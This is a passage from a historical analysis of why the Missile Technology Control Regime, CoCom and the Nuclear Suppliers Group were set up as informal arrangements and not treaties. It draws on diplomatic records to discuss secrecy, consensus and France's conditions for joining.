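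Case-by-case judgment also caused problems. In a second post, also titled *MTCR* (2018), the State Department diplomat describes persuading Brazil's space agency to reopen bidding for ground stations that would receive data from satellites monitoring the Amazon. An American company won the contract, but the Pentagon blocked the export under the MTCR, reasoning that stations able to track satellites could also track a missile test. The diplomat thought this was technically wrong and got the decision reversed, but the argument took months and the Brazilians were furious by the time it ended.

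Other members used the same discretion to be lax. In the winter of 1987–88 it emerged that many West European firms had been supplying Argentina's Condor II, a rocket with a planned range of 800 to 1,000 kilometres, although several of their governments belonged to the MTCR. American intelligence later concluded that the project was meant to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

**A treaty permits whatever it does not forbid.** Governments negotiating a treaty want assurance that it binds them to nothing beyond its text. If a treaty banned missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres while the MTCR restricted them from 300, an exporter could defend selling a 400-kilometre missile by citing the treaty, which would be more binding than the MTCR. Speier calls this "venue shopping" and notes that Iran and other non-aligned countries already objected that the NSG and the Australia Group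 were inconsistent with the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

These objections were a diplomatic nuisance, but the NSG and the Australia Group kept operating. Speier himself credits the NSG with addressing problems the NPT had left unresolved. A treaty could also set minimum rules and explicitly allow parties to be stricter, though buyers might refuse to sign it.

Speier worries that inspections would compromise both sensitive missile technology and commercial secrets, which would also make governments less willing to ratify a treaty. Inspectors need to know a good deal about missiles to tell a permitted component from a forbidden one. This is a sensible objection to inspections, but a treaty doesn't have to include them, and the Biological Weapons Convention doesn't. A political arrangement could also provide for inspections, although Bowen thinks an inspection agency was never realistic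 for a voluntary regime negotiated in secret.

Long treaty talks weaken enforcement. The negotiators are often the same few officials who review intelligence and try to stop particular sales, so the talks leave them less time for that work. Governments also make fewer diplomatic protests about bad exports, to avoid offending their negotiating partners, and may put off building missile defences if they expect a treaty to remove the threat. Sellers hurry to complete deals before the new rules begin, so the talks can temporarily increase the trade they are supposed to stop.

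Speier says that the MTCR took more than four years to negotiate, the NPT about seven and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than a decade, and that the two treaties then took further years to enter into force. He adds that talks on reducing conventional forces in Europe lasted 12 years without producing an agreement.

These figures can't isolate the effect of legal form. The MTCR's founders were seven allied governments, while the treaties involved many more countries with less in common, as Speier acknowledges. The MTCR talks were also shorter partly because they left out the countries with which agreement would have been hardest to reach. The Soviet Union dominated the trade in complete missiles in the 1970s and 1980s. The official explanation for its absence was that talks would be simpler if they began with close allies, but Bowen thinks it more likely that the US government expected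 the Soviets to be uninterested or hostile, given what they gained from their exports. China was not a party either, and its sale to Saudi Arabia of missiles with a range of 2,700 kilometres became public in March 1988.

Speier admits that the MTCR negotiation also hindered enforcement while it lasted. A treaty among the same seven governments would probably have hindered it for longer, though it is hard to say how much longer. For comparison, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union entered into force about six months after it was signed in December 1987.

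Speier's main objection to a global treaty is that buyers would demand rocket technology in return for signing. India and other smaller countries promoted nuclear non-proliferation in the early 1960s because they wanted to stop their neighbours from getting the bomb. Once the nuclear powers joined the talks, countries without nuclear weapons asked for compensation, and Article IV of the NPT promised them "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology. Speier calls this a "Faustian bargain" because some parties have used the article to justify programmes that bring them close to a weapon. In a missile treaty, buyers would ask for space-launch technology, which they could then use to build the missiles they had promised to give up.

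### What treaty supporters proposed

Speier was answering proposals that went well beyond export controls. From 1989, the Soviet Union and some Americans advocated a Global INF treaty, which would have extended the US–Soviet ban on ground-launched missiles to every country. The Acronym Institute later published a similar proposal.

In 1992 some American arms controllers proposed Zero Ballistic Missiles, a worldwide ban on ballistic missiles. The idea had already come up at the 1986 Reykjavik summit, in a plan to eliminate ballistic missiles by 1996. An official assessment of that plan, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, warned that the United States would need missile defences before 1996 in case the Soviet Union cheated.

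Canada, a founder of the MTCR, was proposing its own worldwide ban by 1995. The table compares what the MTCR covers with what the three proposals would cover.

| Arrangement | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Space-launch rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR (1987), export controls | Able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Same threshold | Same threshold |
| Global INF, worldwide ban | Ground-launched, 500–5,500 km | Ground-launched, 500–5,500 km | Not covered |
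| Zero Ballistic Missiles, worldwide ban | All | Not covered | Not covered; parties would receive the technology |
| Canadian proposal, worldwide ban | Ground-launched, 300–5,500 km | Not covered | Not covered |

Speier is right that these proposals had large gaps. The most serious was the omission of space-launch rockets, because the seven MTCR governments had concluded after a year and a half that they could not control missiles without controlling these rockets too. But the proposals also asked the countries that already had missiles to give them up, which the MTCR did not. A worldwide ban on possession would also make some cheating easier to detect. For example, if all ballistic missiles were banned, no country could pass off the test of a forbidden type as the test of a permitted one.

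A Canadian official told Speier in 1995 that the solution had to rest on "enduring rules of international law", and that the MTCR was an ad hoc response, not a long-term answer. Countries are more likely to support a rule they helped write, and have less reason to resent one that applies equally to everyone. The MTCR had neither advantage, because seven suppliers wrote its rules in secret and kept their own missiles.

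Ozga also favoured a legally binding instrument, mainly because MTCR members applied the guidelines inconsistently and had no collective response to violations. Ozga thought a more formal structure would discourage violations by implying a greater national commitment. The instrument would contain clear export guidelines and a procedure for settling disputes. But it would also guarantee access to dual-use technology for peaceful purposes, which is close to the bargain Speier feared.

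### A treaty among the same suppliers

Speier often combines the question of whether an agreement should be legally binding with the separate question of whether it should include buyers. The seven governments could have signed a treaty among themselves that contained the 1987 guidelines, with no inspectors and no promise to supply rockets. Speier doesn't examine this option, and neither do the three proposals he criticises.

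His strongest argument would not apply to such a treaty, because the buyers would not be negotiating it. His objection to inspections wouldn't apply either. The list could be harder to amend, and governments might treat the text as the limit of their duties, but these disadvantages are much smaller than the ones he finds in a global treaty.

Staying informal did not protect the MTCR from the space-launch bargain either. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993) describes an American offer to lift sanctions on South Africa if it gave up military missiles, followed the MTCR's export rules and limited itself to "peaceful" space launchers under some form of inspection. In September 1993 the Clinton administration went further, adopting a policy that required prospective members to give up only "offensive ballistic missiles" and let them keep their space-launch programmes. The United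 States would consider exporting to those programmes once the countries had joined. Previously, countries had in practice needed to end the programmes that the regime targeted before they could join, and this had helped persuade Argentina to dismantle the Condor.

Speier thought this change was mainly for Brazil's benefit, and he presents it as a warning about what would happen in a global treaty. But it seems to be better evidence that pressure for such changes comes from recruiting countries with rocket programmes, whatever the legal form. A treaty containing the 1987 rule on space-launch rockets might even have resisted that pressure better, since a government can change its own policy more easily than a treaty text. In 2020, for instance, the United States decided on its own to treat some slower drones less strictly, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet*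 (2020) describes.

It is also unclear how far Speier's arguments explain the decision in the 1980s. He was writing several years later to oppose new treaty proposals, and some of his evidence comes from after 1987. He doesn't say who suggested the treaty features or who rejected them. According to the State Department diplomat, the main person who wanted a treaty was Perle, whose principal assistant on missile technology was Speier, but the allies refused. Their refusal would support the explanation that nothing stronger was available.

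There are reasons to be cautious about both accounts. The diplomat left the talks before they finished, wrote about them some thirty years later, and wrongly places the agreement after Reagan's presidency. Vann Van Diepen, who led the US government's work on the MTCR from 1991 to 2006, warns in a foreword to Speier's case study that it reflects Speier's perspective, "including a dislike of the State Department".

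The two accounts are compatible if the allies ruled out a treaty early on and the negotiators then decided, for Speier's reasons, not to give the suppliers' group a review body or inspectors. This seems most likely, because the diplomat gives specific reasons for the allies' refusal, while Speier's reasons mostly concern enforcement machinery. If so, flexibility better explains why the MTCR has so little structure than why it isn't a treaty.

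Van Diepen also forecasts that any new non-proliferation arrangements governments manage to negotiate in the near to medium term are "much more likely" to be non-binding coalitions of the willing than formal treaties, and he regards the MTCR as a useful model for them. This forecast is about what governments will be able to agree on, so one could accept it and still think, as the Canadian official did, that a treaty would be better.

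## CoCom: secrecy, domestic opposition and deniability

By the time the allies resisted a missile treaty in the 1980s, they had worked with the United States in CoCom for over thirty years, also without a treaty. The usual explanation is that West European governments were willing to restrict trade with the Soviet bloc, but not to defend the policy openly at home or accept a legal duty to carry it out. On this view, Washington had to choose between an informal group and no group. Much of this seems right, though the best evidence that anyone refused a treaty comes from decades after CoCom's founding.

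### How the group began

The United States started licensing its exports to Europe in March 1948. Later that month the Cabinet told officials to seek "parallel action" from Western Europe and Canada, according to *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret Commerce Department staff study. Washington was therefore asking each government to adopt similar controls under its own laws, not to make a joint legal commitment.

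The Europeans discussed this request discreetly. On 17 January 1949, officials from Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland met informally in Paris. The British and French kept the Americans out because they expected the others to speak more freely without them. Siegbert (1949), deputy head of the Marshall Plan mission in London, passed on the British account. Most countries didn't want Eastern Europe to see the controls as a declaration of economic warfare. The Italian representative was "almost inaudible" and talked only about Italy's recent trade agreement with the Soviet Union.

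Britain could keep the talks secret but not its own controls, because it had to issue a parliamentary order that would raise questions in the Commons. The Foreign Office insisted that the order contain no hint of discrimination. Officials therefore planned to require licences for exports to every destination and then issue open licences for the Commonwealth, the Americas and Western Europe. For a few goods, they might skip licences and deal directly with manufacturers.

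Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States held further meetings in October 1949 and formed a Consultative Group to set policy. In January 1950 the group agreed to create a permanent Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, for the daily work, and the whole organisation soon became known as CoCom. The CIA's *Intel for Economic Defense* describes the original group as "secret, informal, voluntary".

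Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that CoCom rested on neither a treaty nor an executive agreement. An executive agreement would have bound the United States without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so fear that the Senate would reject a treaty can't fully explain why CoCom had no legal force. OTA also doubted that any written understanding had ever existed, and thought the members had most likely made a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously.

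CoCom's members wrote down a good deal about how to operate, but they apparently never wrote a founding document committing them to follow the control lists. The Commerce Department study records that the Consultative Group approved the lists and basic principles in May 1950. Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, adds that members recorded agreements on procedure as footnotes to the lists.

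### What governments said about publicity in 1951

OTA reports that several European governments doubted the embargo's legality and many feared for their neutrality. It also cites a conference paper by Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre for the suggestion that publicity might have forced some members to withdraw, because of domestic pressure or conflict with their own laws. We can partly check this suggestion because Washington asked the members in May 1951 whether it could make CoCom public.

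On 10 May 1951 the Senate unanimously voted to cut off economic aid to any country that sold the Soviet bloc goods useful for making weapons. In *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic Offices* (1951), Secretary of State Dean Acheson blamed the vote largely on secrecy, because his department had been unable to show Congress how much the allies were cooperating. He told American embassies to seek permission to publish CoCom's existence, its membership and a detailed description of the embargoed goods on List I. If possible, he also wanted to publish List II, which covered goods that members could export in limited quantities.

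The table gives the replies, mostly from a second telegram of the same title, sent by the State Department on 12 May (1951).

| Government | Reply on publication | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| France | Strongly objected | Coming elections; talks among the four powers |
| Italy | Opposed, then reluctantly agreed | Coming elections; only if absolutely essential |
| Britain | Agreed if it was essential and the others did | List II must stay secret |
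| Netherlands | Agreed if the others did | Reservation on List II; wanted the statement to explain Western Europe's dependence on Soviet-bloc supplies |
| Belgium | Agreed | Wanted the statement to mention exceptions that let countries honour existing obligations |
| West Germany, Canada, Denmark | Agreed if the others did | None recorded |
| Norway | No final reply | An official expected reluctant agreement if the "great powers" agreed |

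The French ambassador, Henri Bonnet, gave Acheson his government's objections in person. The Truman Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1951) records him saying that France was already in an election period and that the trade controls "had never been disclosed to the French people". He was willing to let the Americans use the information privately. When an American official replied that the operation was in fact no longer secret, Bonnet said he was certain that people in France did not know about it.

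Some of the embargo's targets knew about it. The British had told Siegbert in January 1949 that the Poles were well aware of the draft list and had practically asked for a copy during trade negotiations. Secrecy therefore protected the French government mainly from its own voters.

The replies are good evidence that France and Italy wanted secrecy for domestic reasons, but weaker evidence that publicity would have broken up CoCom. None of the nine governments threatened to leave, and most would have accepted publication if the others did. None called the embargo illegal, although Belgium's "existing obligations" were presumably trade contracts or agreements that conflicted with it. The summaries are brief and hurried, and governments may have raised legal doubts elsewhere. But the claim that publicity would have forced members to withdraw remains an inference from 1979.

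The State Department gave its report to congressional committees in confidence and planned to publish it only if necessary. Congress passed the amendment anyway on 21 May, according to the department's *Editorial Note*. The secrecy that helped the French government at home had made it harder for the American government to defend aid to France.

### Whether anyone refused a treaty

Nobody proposed a treaty in these exchanges, so the exchanges are not evidence that anyone refused one. West German officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment in the late 1970s that CoCom would probably collapse if members made it formal. They expected other governments, notably the French, to refuse to acknowledge it publicly. They also thought ratification would force parliaments to debate the embargo openly, making the embargo less effective.

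These were German predictions about what the French would do, but French officials told OTA that they wanted a looser CoCom, with general guidelines rather than case-by-case discussion of exports. Other European officials said that Italy was even more reluctant than France to admit its membership, although CoCom's president was Italian. OTA suggested that this might be connected with the Italian Communist Party's share of the vote, just under a third. Italy's worry about elections in 1951 makes that more plausible.

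The most direct evidence is from the 1980s, when, according to Raanan, the United States tried to put CoCom on a treaty basis and West European delegates resisted, saying their parliaments would not approve it. The delegates may have been using their parliaments as an excuse, but they did refuse a proposal for a stronger arrangement.

The answer would probably have been the same in 1949. A French government that would not admit to the controls before an election could hardly have asked the National Assembly to ratify them. Still, we are inferring the founders' reasons from what governments said later.

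### Neutral countries that denied cooperating

Sweden and Switzerland attended the Paris meeting in January 1949 but refused to join even an informal group, saying membership was incompatible with their neutrality. Using CoCom's archives and several national ones, Jensen-Eriksen (2019) points out in *No room for neutrality?* that international law did not restrict a neutral country's trade in the Cold War, because it was not legally a war. The difficulty was political. Swiss officials warned in 1949 that if their talks with the Americans became public, they would have to deny flatly that they intended to cooperate.

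Sweden and Switzerland cooperated after the United States held up exports they needed. In June 1951 the American ambassador in Stockholm and Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official, reached an unofficial agreement. Sweden assured the United States that it would not re-export American strategic goods to the East and would avoid selling its own there if possible. In July the Swiss agreed orally to limit many strategic exports to an "essential" level. Both governments could still say that they set their own trade policies.

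The Swedish government told firms to refuse Eastern bloc orders for goods on CoCom's lists unless the government had approved the sale. Firms were to hide the real reason from customers by claiming that they lacked production capacity or raw materials.

This deniability had disadvantages for the neutrals. Because they were outside CoCom, they had to keep proving to the Americans that they could be trusted, and they could not join other small countries in blocking American proposals. Denmark, a member, kept a fairly independent trade policy, while Sweden made extensive concessions in practice. Polish buyers who failed to get ball bearings from Sweden got them from NATO countries instead. The neutrals still benefited from staying out, because their restrictions were generally looser. During the Korean War they supplied roughly half of what non-communist countries sold to Europe's socialist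 states.

### How CoCom held together without legal obligation

In its early years CoCom depended heavily on American money. According to OTA, the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. A government had more to lose by offending Washington than by giving up Eastern customers. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and trade with Eastern Europe had grown to nearly $2.5 billion.

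Congress tried to make the threat explicit in the Battle Act, which President Truman signed on 26 October 1951 and which replaced the amendment passed in May. The act provided for ending aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but let the president continue the aid if stopping it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". The United States never cut off aid under the act, and CoCom's exceptions procedure helped it avoid doing so. An ally that wanted to ship an embargoed item could ask CoCom for an exception, and if the United States agreed, the president could cite the exception as grounds for continuing aid.

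The sanctions may still have deterred some sales, but we can't tell how many. OTA thinks the State Department's annual report to Congress may also have deterred some, because it listed the countries, products and values involved. Being listed would have been most embarrassing for a government that had not told its voters about the embargo.

The allies also wanted to know that others were making the same sacrifice. When they were discussing with the United States whether to cancel deliveries already promised to the East, American representatives reported that some members would probably be unwilling to cancel unless they knew that others were doing so (telegram, State Department records, 1952). The two machine-tool suppliers faced the same problem, and regular meetings helped with this even without a legal obligation.

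The unanimity rule made membership safer because no government had to accept a control it had opposed. The Commerce Department study calls the rule "indispensable" to the group's existence, but also describes how American negotiators worked around it by winning over the other members until only one objector was left. The rule also restricted members, because once an item was on the embargo list, a government needed every other member's consent to sell it.

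Exceptions relieved much of that pressure. Representatives met weekly in Paris to consider requests for one-off sales, and approved most of them. In 1977 they had 1,087 requests before them and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. It had also submitted 419 of the 1,087 requests, probably because American firms led in computers. A government that could not get approval could declare a "national interest exception" and sell anyway. A State Department official told OTA that this had happened about 12 times in 30 years.

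Governments could also avoid a CoCom vote. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it approached other governments at the highest political level instead of going through CoCom. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, from the early 1980s, says CoCom's greatest weakness was perhaps that it relied on exporters to report their sales and on governments to submit them for approval.

Raanan argues that CoCom had nevertheless become a "de facto binding treaty". Members put its lists into national law and relied on one another to enforce them, so a court might not allow a member to deny that it was bound. He also cites the pressure on Japan and Norway after their firms sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom did constrain its members, but that doesn't make it legally binding. The United States applied that pressure partly by passing its own sanctions,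 not by bringing a legal claim under CoCom. The national interest exceptions also suggest that members thought they were free to refuse a decision.

A 1962 attempt to use NATO suggests that a treaty organisation would not automatically have done better than CoCom. The United States wanted to stop its allies selling large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline. Knowing that Britain would not agree in CoCom, it got the embargo through NATO instead. West Germany forced its companies to cancel contracts, but Britain ignored the decision. OTA attributes the different responses to American political leverage, which was greater over Bonn than over the other allies. The episode doesn't show how an export-control treaty would have worked, because the treaty behind NATO contained no such embargo.

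Aid can't explain why CoCom lasted after aid declined. West German, French and Japanese officials told OTA they would restrict military exports even without CoCom, and they valued having a regular place to talk. They disagreed with Washington mainly about dual-use goods. The United States also kept some commercial leverage, since French firms often needed American permission to re-export products containing American technology.

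### What the secrecy protected

CoCom's industrial list was secret, but member governments had to publish national lists so that companies knew which goods needed a licence. OTA pointed out that anyone could work out the secret list from the American one, which marked whether each item was controlled multilaterally or only by the United States.

Suppose the American list contained only a milling machine, a computer, a pump and a type of steel. If it marked the pump and the steel as unilateral American controls, any reader, including a Soviet official, could work out that the milling machine and the computer were on CoCom's list.

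CoCom did not disclose who had proposed an item, what a government had demanded in return for accepting it, or which exceptions members had granted. American officials also treated evidence of violations by member governments as highly sensitive and preferred to settle such cases quietly at a high level.

Governments also used secrecy to control how the public saw their decisions. In July 1954, before a major relaxation of the embargo, American and British officials agreed that any announcement should stress a "tighter and more enforceable control system" and mention new controls as well as relaxed ones, according to another telegram in the State Department's records (1954). This emphasis was selective, since the Commerce Department study shows that the embargo list fell from about 260 items to 170 and the list of quantity limits from about 90 to 20, while members added only "a few items".

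CoCom could avoid parliamentary questions too. In the 1980s a committee of the European Parliament invited a CoCom official to testify, and CoCom never replied, even after the Parliament's president intervened. *COCOM*, a paper published by the National Academies in the United States, describes this and a possible conflict with European Community law. The Community's founding treaty allowed members to restrict trade in military goods for security reasons, but the officials interviewed for the paper thought national controls on dual-use trade within the Community broke the treaty. This gives some support to the claim that CoCom clashed with members' laws, though the possible conflict arose long after CoCom was founded.

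### What the regimes keep confidential today

Today's four main regimes are much more open than CoCom was. They publish their members' names, guidelines and control lists, and usually issue a short statement after their annual meetings. But they keep confidential the licence refusals that members report, intelligence about buyers, most proposals for changing the lists, and their discussions. The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document says that members will treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communications, including their reports on arms transfers and dual-use licences.

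Members have good practical reasons to keep notices of refusal secret. A notice may name the buyer, the item and the suspected use. If members published it, the buyer would learn that officials had detected the purchase, and competing firms would learn that an order was available.

Confidentiality also leaves governments some deniability, though they can no longer deny belonging to a regime. A government that blocks a proposal under the consensus rule need not defend its objection in public, and outsiders may learn about the objection only if another government tells them.

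A treaty could protect most of this information as well. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a confidentiality annex, under which its organisation classifies sensitive information and limits access to it. Staff must sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a commission handles disputes over alleged breaches.

A treaty would make the commitment itself much harder to hide, since ratification and registration are normally public. That was a serious obstacle for France in 1951, and a greater one for Sweden and Switzerland. Secrecy is a much weaker reason to avoid a treaty now that the regimes publish their membership.

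## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: an agreement France could join

France, which had objected to publicity about CoCom in 1951, had the most influence over the form of the NSG in 1975. It sold nuclear plants abroad and had refused to sign the NPT, though it promised to behave as if it had signed. American and British files from 1974 to 1978 record France's conditions for joining and the concessions the other suppliers made to include it.

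### A committee without France

American officials worried about nuclear exports before India's test in May 1974. The National Security Council's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), finished that March, describes the Zangger Committee's results after three years of hard bargaining. The committee's trigger list had nine reactor items, plus fuel-fabrication plants and the plants and equipment for enrichment and reprocessing. Both enrichment and reprocessing can produce material for bombs, because enrichment concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

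The list left out technology, because the NPT does not require safeguards when a supplier transfers only know-how. A company could therefore sell the designs for an enrichment plant without triggering the safeguards that would apply to the plant itself.

France was not a member of the committee, and several members said they would give the list final approval only if France accepted it too. Otherwise France could undercut them by selling the same goods without safeguards to countries outside the NPT. European Community law also barred member states from restricting trade with one another, so those on the committee might not be allowed to demand that France promise not to re-export their goods. The officials warned that the whole arrangement could collapse.

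They did not think CoCom could help, since nearly all the countries that worried them were outside the Soviet bloc. They recommended private talks leading to "general understandings" among as many suppliers as possible.

India's test made this more urgent. India had produced the plutonium in a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". In August his advisers offered him a choice between a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters and a larger, well-publicised conference. Kissinger chose the small meeting, probably because it would be easier to manage and more likely to reach consensus, according to *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), a collection published by the National Security Archive,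 a Washington research group.

A public forum was already available in the NPT review conference, due in May 1975. In *Verification Panel Meeting on Non-Proliferation*, Sonnenfeldt, Lodal and Elliott advised Kissinger to keep proposals on reprocessing out of it. The treaty did not mention reprocessing, and most participants would probably think the United States was trying to avoid its duty under Article IV to share nuclear technology. A meeting of suppliers would include no buyers to make that complaint.

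### What France feared and what Kissinger promised

President Ford and Kissinger raised the idea of a nuclear suppliers' group with the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, in Martinique in December 1974. According to the American *Memorandum of Conversation*, Giscard was sympathetic but wary because of CoCom, which had taken three years to clear a sale of electronics to Poland. Kissinger assured him that suppliers in the new group would agree on safeguards and could then sell as many reactors as they liked without asking a central authority. The French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, still worried about "an international body with strong controls".

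In talks over the following months, French officials said they feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves". They also worried that France would be isolated at a conference, pressed to adopt unacceptable policies, or seen as a "renegade" on proliferation. According to the National Security Archive, they did not want to be accused of helping suppliers "gang up" on countries outside the NPT. They saw political danger in an American proposal for stricter conditions on exports to unstable regions.

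British diplomats heard similar concerns. *Pages 5-7 from FCO 66751* (2023), a summary of Foreign Office messages, reports that France was willing to attend a first meeting but wanted assurances about informality, confidentiality and the creation of formal institutions.

Sauvagnargues set out his conditions on 7 April 1975, and Kissinger gave the French ambassador a written reply on 18 April, five days before the first meeting. The text is in the State Department's *Exploratory Meeting of Nuclear Suppliers* (1975).

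| Subject | What Kissinger promised |
|---|---|
| Decisions | Only by common agreement, without pressure on individual suppliers |
| Meetings | Confidential and informal |
| Enforcement | No formal institution to enforce decisions |
| Commitments | Possible provisions for exceptions or release |
| Existing contracts | Decisions not retroactive "as a general rule", though particular cases might need discussion |
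| France's position outside the NPT | No discrimination against France by other suppliers |

The promise that the group would decide by consensus mattered most, because it gave France a veto. France had less reason to fear isolation when the other suppliers could not adopt a policy without it and then blame it for staying out.

Kissinger also agreed to discuss separately French complaints about CoCom and about American licensing of nuclear technology. The French wanted CoCom to treat reactor exports more leniently and were planning to sell the Soviet Union 6 to 12 power reactors. Elliott and Lodal, in *Instructions to the U.S. Delegations to the Nuclear Suppliers' Conference*, thought France would see concessions on these matters as partly in exchange for its attendance. Informality and consensus seem to have been necessary to bring France in, but they may not have been enough.

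### Why the other suppliers waited for France

By late December 1974 Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union had agreed to attend. West Germany would come only "if all key suppliers" did, which meant France had to attend, and Japan had not replied. American officials thought neither West Germany nor Japan was likely to join without France.

The reason was mostly commercial, because German firms could lose orders to French ones that asked for weaker safeguards. The United States had the same worry. When officials discussed a nuclear deal with Iran in April 1975, Kissinger remarked that "if we don't sell it to them, the French will", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*.

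West Germany was also about to sell Brazil nuclear technology, including a reprocessing plant, under safeguards that American officials considered too loose. They could not expect West Germany to attend the suppliers' talks unless France did, and without West Germany there they could not raise the sale with the other suppliers.

The seven governments met in London on 23 April 1975. Elliott and Lodal reported afterwards, in *Follow-on Nuclear Suppliers Conference*, that the other six governments, whatever their own views, would not accept conditions stricter than those France would accept.

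The Soviet Union was easier to recruit. It had sponsored the NPT, followed non-proliferation rules in its nuclear dealings, and agreed to comply with the Zangger list without joining the committee. It was not yet a major nuclear exporter, but it could become one. Kissinger told Giscard that he did not want suppliers to compete by offering weaker safeguards, "especially on the part of the Soviet Union".

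His advisers worried most that Moscow might dislike being the only communist government among American allies. They suggested telling the Soviets that the group would be the "nucleus" of a larger one that could include their own allies.

### The price of consensus

The hardest dispute was over full-scope safeguards, under which a supplier sells only to a country that accepts inspection of all its nuclear facilities. The alternative was to require safeguards only on the goods and technology in the contract.

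Suppose a country buys a French reactor and later builds a second one to its own design, using its own uranium. If safeguards cover only the contract, inspectors monitor the French reactor and the plutonium made in it, but not the second reactor. Under full-scope safeguards, they inspect both.

The United States had included full-scope safeguards in its first proposals, and Canada pressed for them in September 1975. Britain and the Soviet Union also wanted stricter rules than France did. But the French considered full-scope safeguards "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", according to the summary in Vest (1975), *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting*. They argued that safeguards on all material produced in exported facilities would have practically the same effect. In the example, however, those safeguards would not cover the second reactor, because it uses nothing from the first.

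Elliott and Lodal had considered a tougher approach before that meeting. They thought most suppliers would support at least some stronger rules and that the United States could probably isolate France and West Germany. They advised against trying because Washington had promised not to isolate France, had little commercial leverage over either country, and might cause the talks to collapse. The United States might also have used its "special nuclear assistance" to France as leverage, but Ford had already committed himself to much of it. Kissinger approved their advice. Stricter rules were therefore unavailable partly because the United States was unwilling to take the risks of pursuing them.

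The suppliers completed their guidelines in November 1975. Buyers had to promise not to use imports in any nuclear explosive, to protect them against theft and sabotage, and to accept IAEA safeguards on everything on the trigger list. Safeguards also had to cover any plant that a buyer copied from imported enrichment or reprocessing technology. Unlike the Zangger Committee's list, the new list included know-how, such as how to run a gas centrifuge plant. It still omitted dual-use goods, which the NSG began to control only in 1992.

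France agreed only to consider full-scope safeguards in the future. The United States proposed requiring suppliers to help run any enrichment or reprocessing plant they exported, but this became a non-binding recommendation. In early 1975, French officials had predicted that the result would be the "least common denominator", and George Vest, who was handling the talks for the State Department, replied that this was "the nature of such activities".

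The new rules did not stop the sales that had caused the most concern. Elliott and Marcum write in *Conclusion of the Nuclear Suppliers Agreement* that the rules would not have prevented West Germany's deal with Brazil. Governments handled that deal and France's planned sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan in bilateral talks. The State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976) records that when Kissinger wrote to the French minister, Sauvagnargues, about the Pakistan sale that year, Sauvagnargues replied that it was consistent with the principles agreed in London.

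Speier later warned that exporters would treat a missile treaty as permission for anything it did not forbid. Sauvagnargues had already used a political understanding that way, which suggests that the risk comes from writing down agreed rules rather than making them legally binding.

The talks may still have influenced France more than the guidelines alone suggest. Elliott and Marcum reported that France had apparently decided not to export reprocessing technology in future, and to cancel a planned sale to South Korea. They thought the discussions had made both France and West Germany more sensitive to proliferation.

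### Adding members

In 1976 the seven founders brought in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Switzerland joined in 1977, making fifteen. Flexible membership let the group begin with the suppliers that mattered most, include a country outside the NPT and add others without waiting for anyone to ratify an accession.

The NSG was presumably easier for neutral Sweden and Switzerland to join than CoCom, because it included governments from both sides of the Cold War and did not target either side.

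The founders could also leave countries out. India is still not a member, although Giscard told Ford that it "would be important to have India" and Kissinger worried that India might start selling nuclear materials itself. Kissinger expected India to accept multilateral safeguards, but not ones that applied only to India.

A treaty could also have started with seven parties and admitted others later, without requiring any of them to belong to the NPT. A political arrangement made it simpler to add members, but it did not make a larger group easier to run, since every new member gained a veto.

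In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed adding full-scope safeguards to the guidelines. Most delegations supported the draft, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British report, but France did not. The Carter administration, which took office that January, also campaigned for the change, but France and West Germany opposed it.

France again feared isolation and talked about leaving, arguing that the group had "fully achieved" its objectives. Washington persuaded France to stay. The NSG stopped meeting in 1978 without resolving the dispute, and adopted full-scope safeguards only after meetings resumed in the 1990s.

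### From secret meetings to published guidelines

Confidentiality helped bring France into the group, and members at first worried a good deal about leaks. After the *Financial Times* described the state of the talks in October 1975, officials discussed whether the article might make it harder to secure French cooperation, according to *Pages 53-59 from FCO 66758* (2023).

The secret did not last long. In February 1976 the British MP Robin Cook asked whether the government would press for full-scope safeguards in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *HC Deb 18 February 1976 vol 905 c1275* (1976), from Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that the minister, David Ennals, gave an "absolute assurance" that it would. According to a British embassy letter summarised in *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023), the Soviet news agency TASS also reported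 on a meeting of the "London Club" that year and named eleven participating countries.

At the June 1976 meeting, Sweden and some other members wanted to announce the group's existence to make buyers less suspicious of it. Others argued that confidentiality kept it flexible and effective, according to *Pages 20-23 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023). By November the members had agreed that governments could disclose the group's existence and membership but would keep its work secret until they finished revising the guidelines. *Pages 2-3 from FCO 66846 Nuclear Suppliers Group; Policy*, a summary of the British chairman's report, adds that Britain planned off-the-record briefings for selected journalists.

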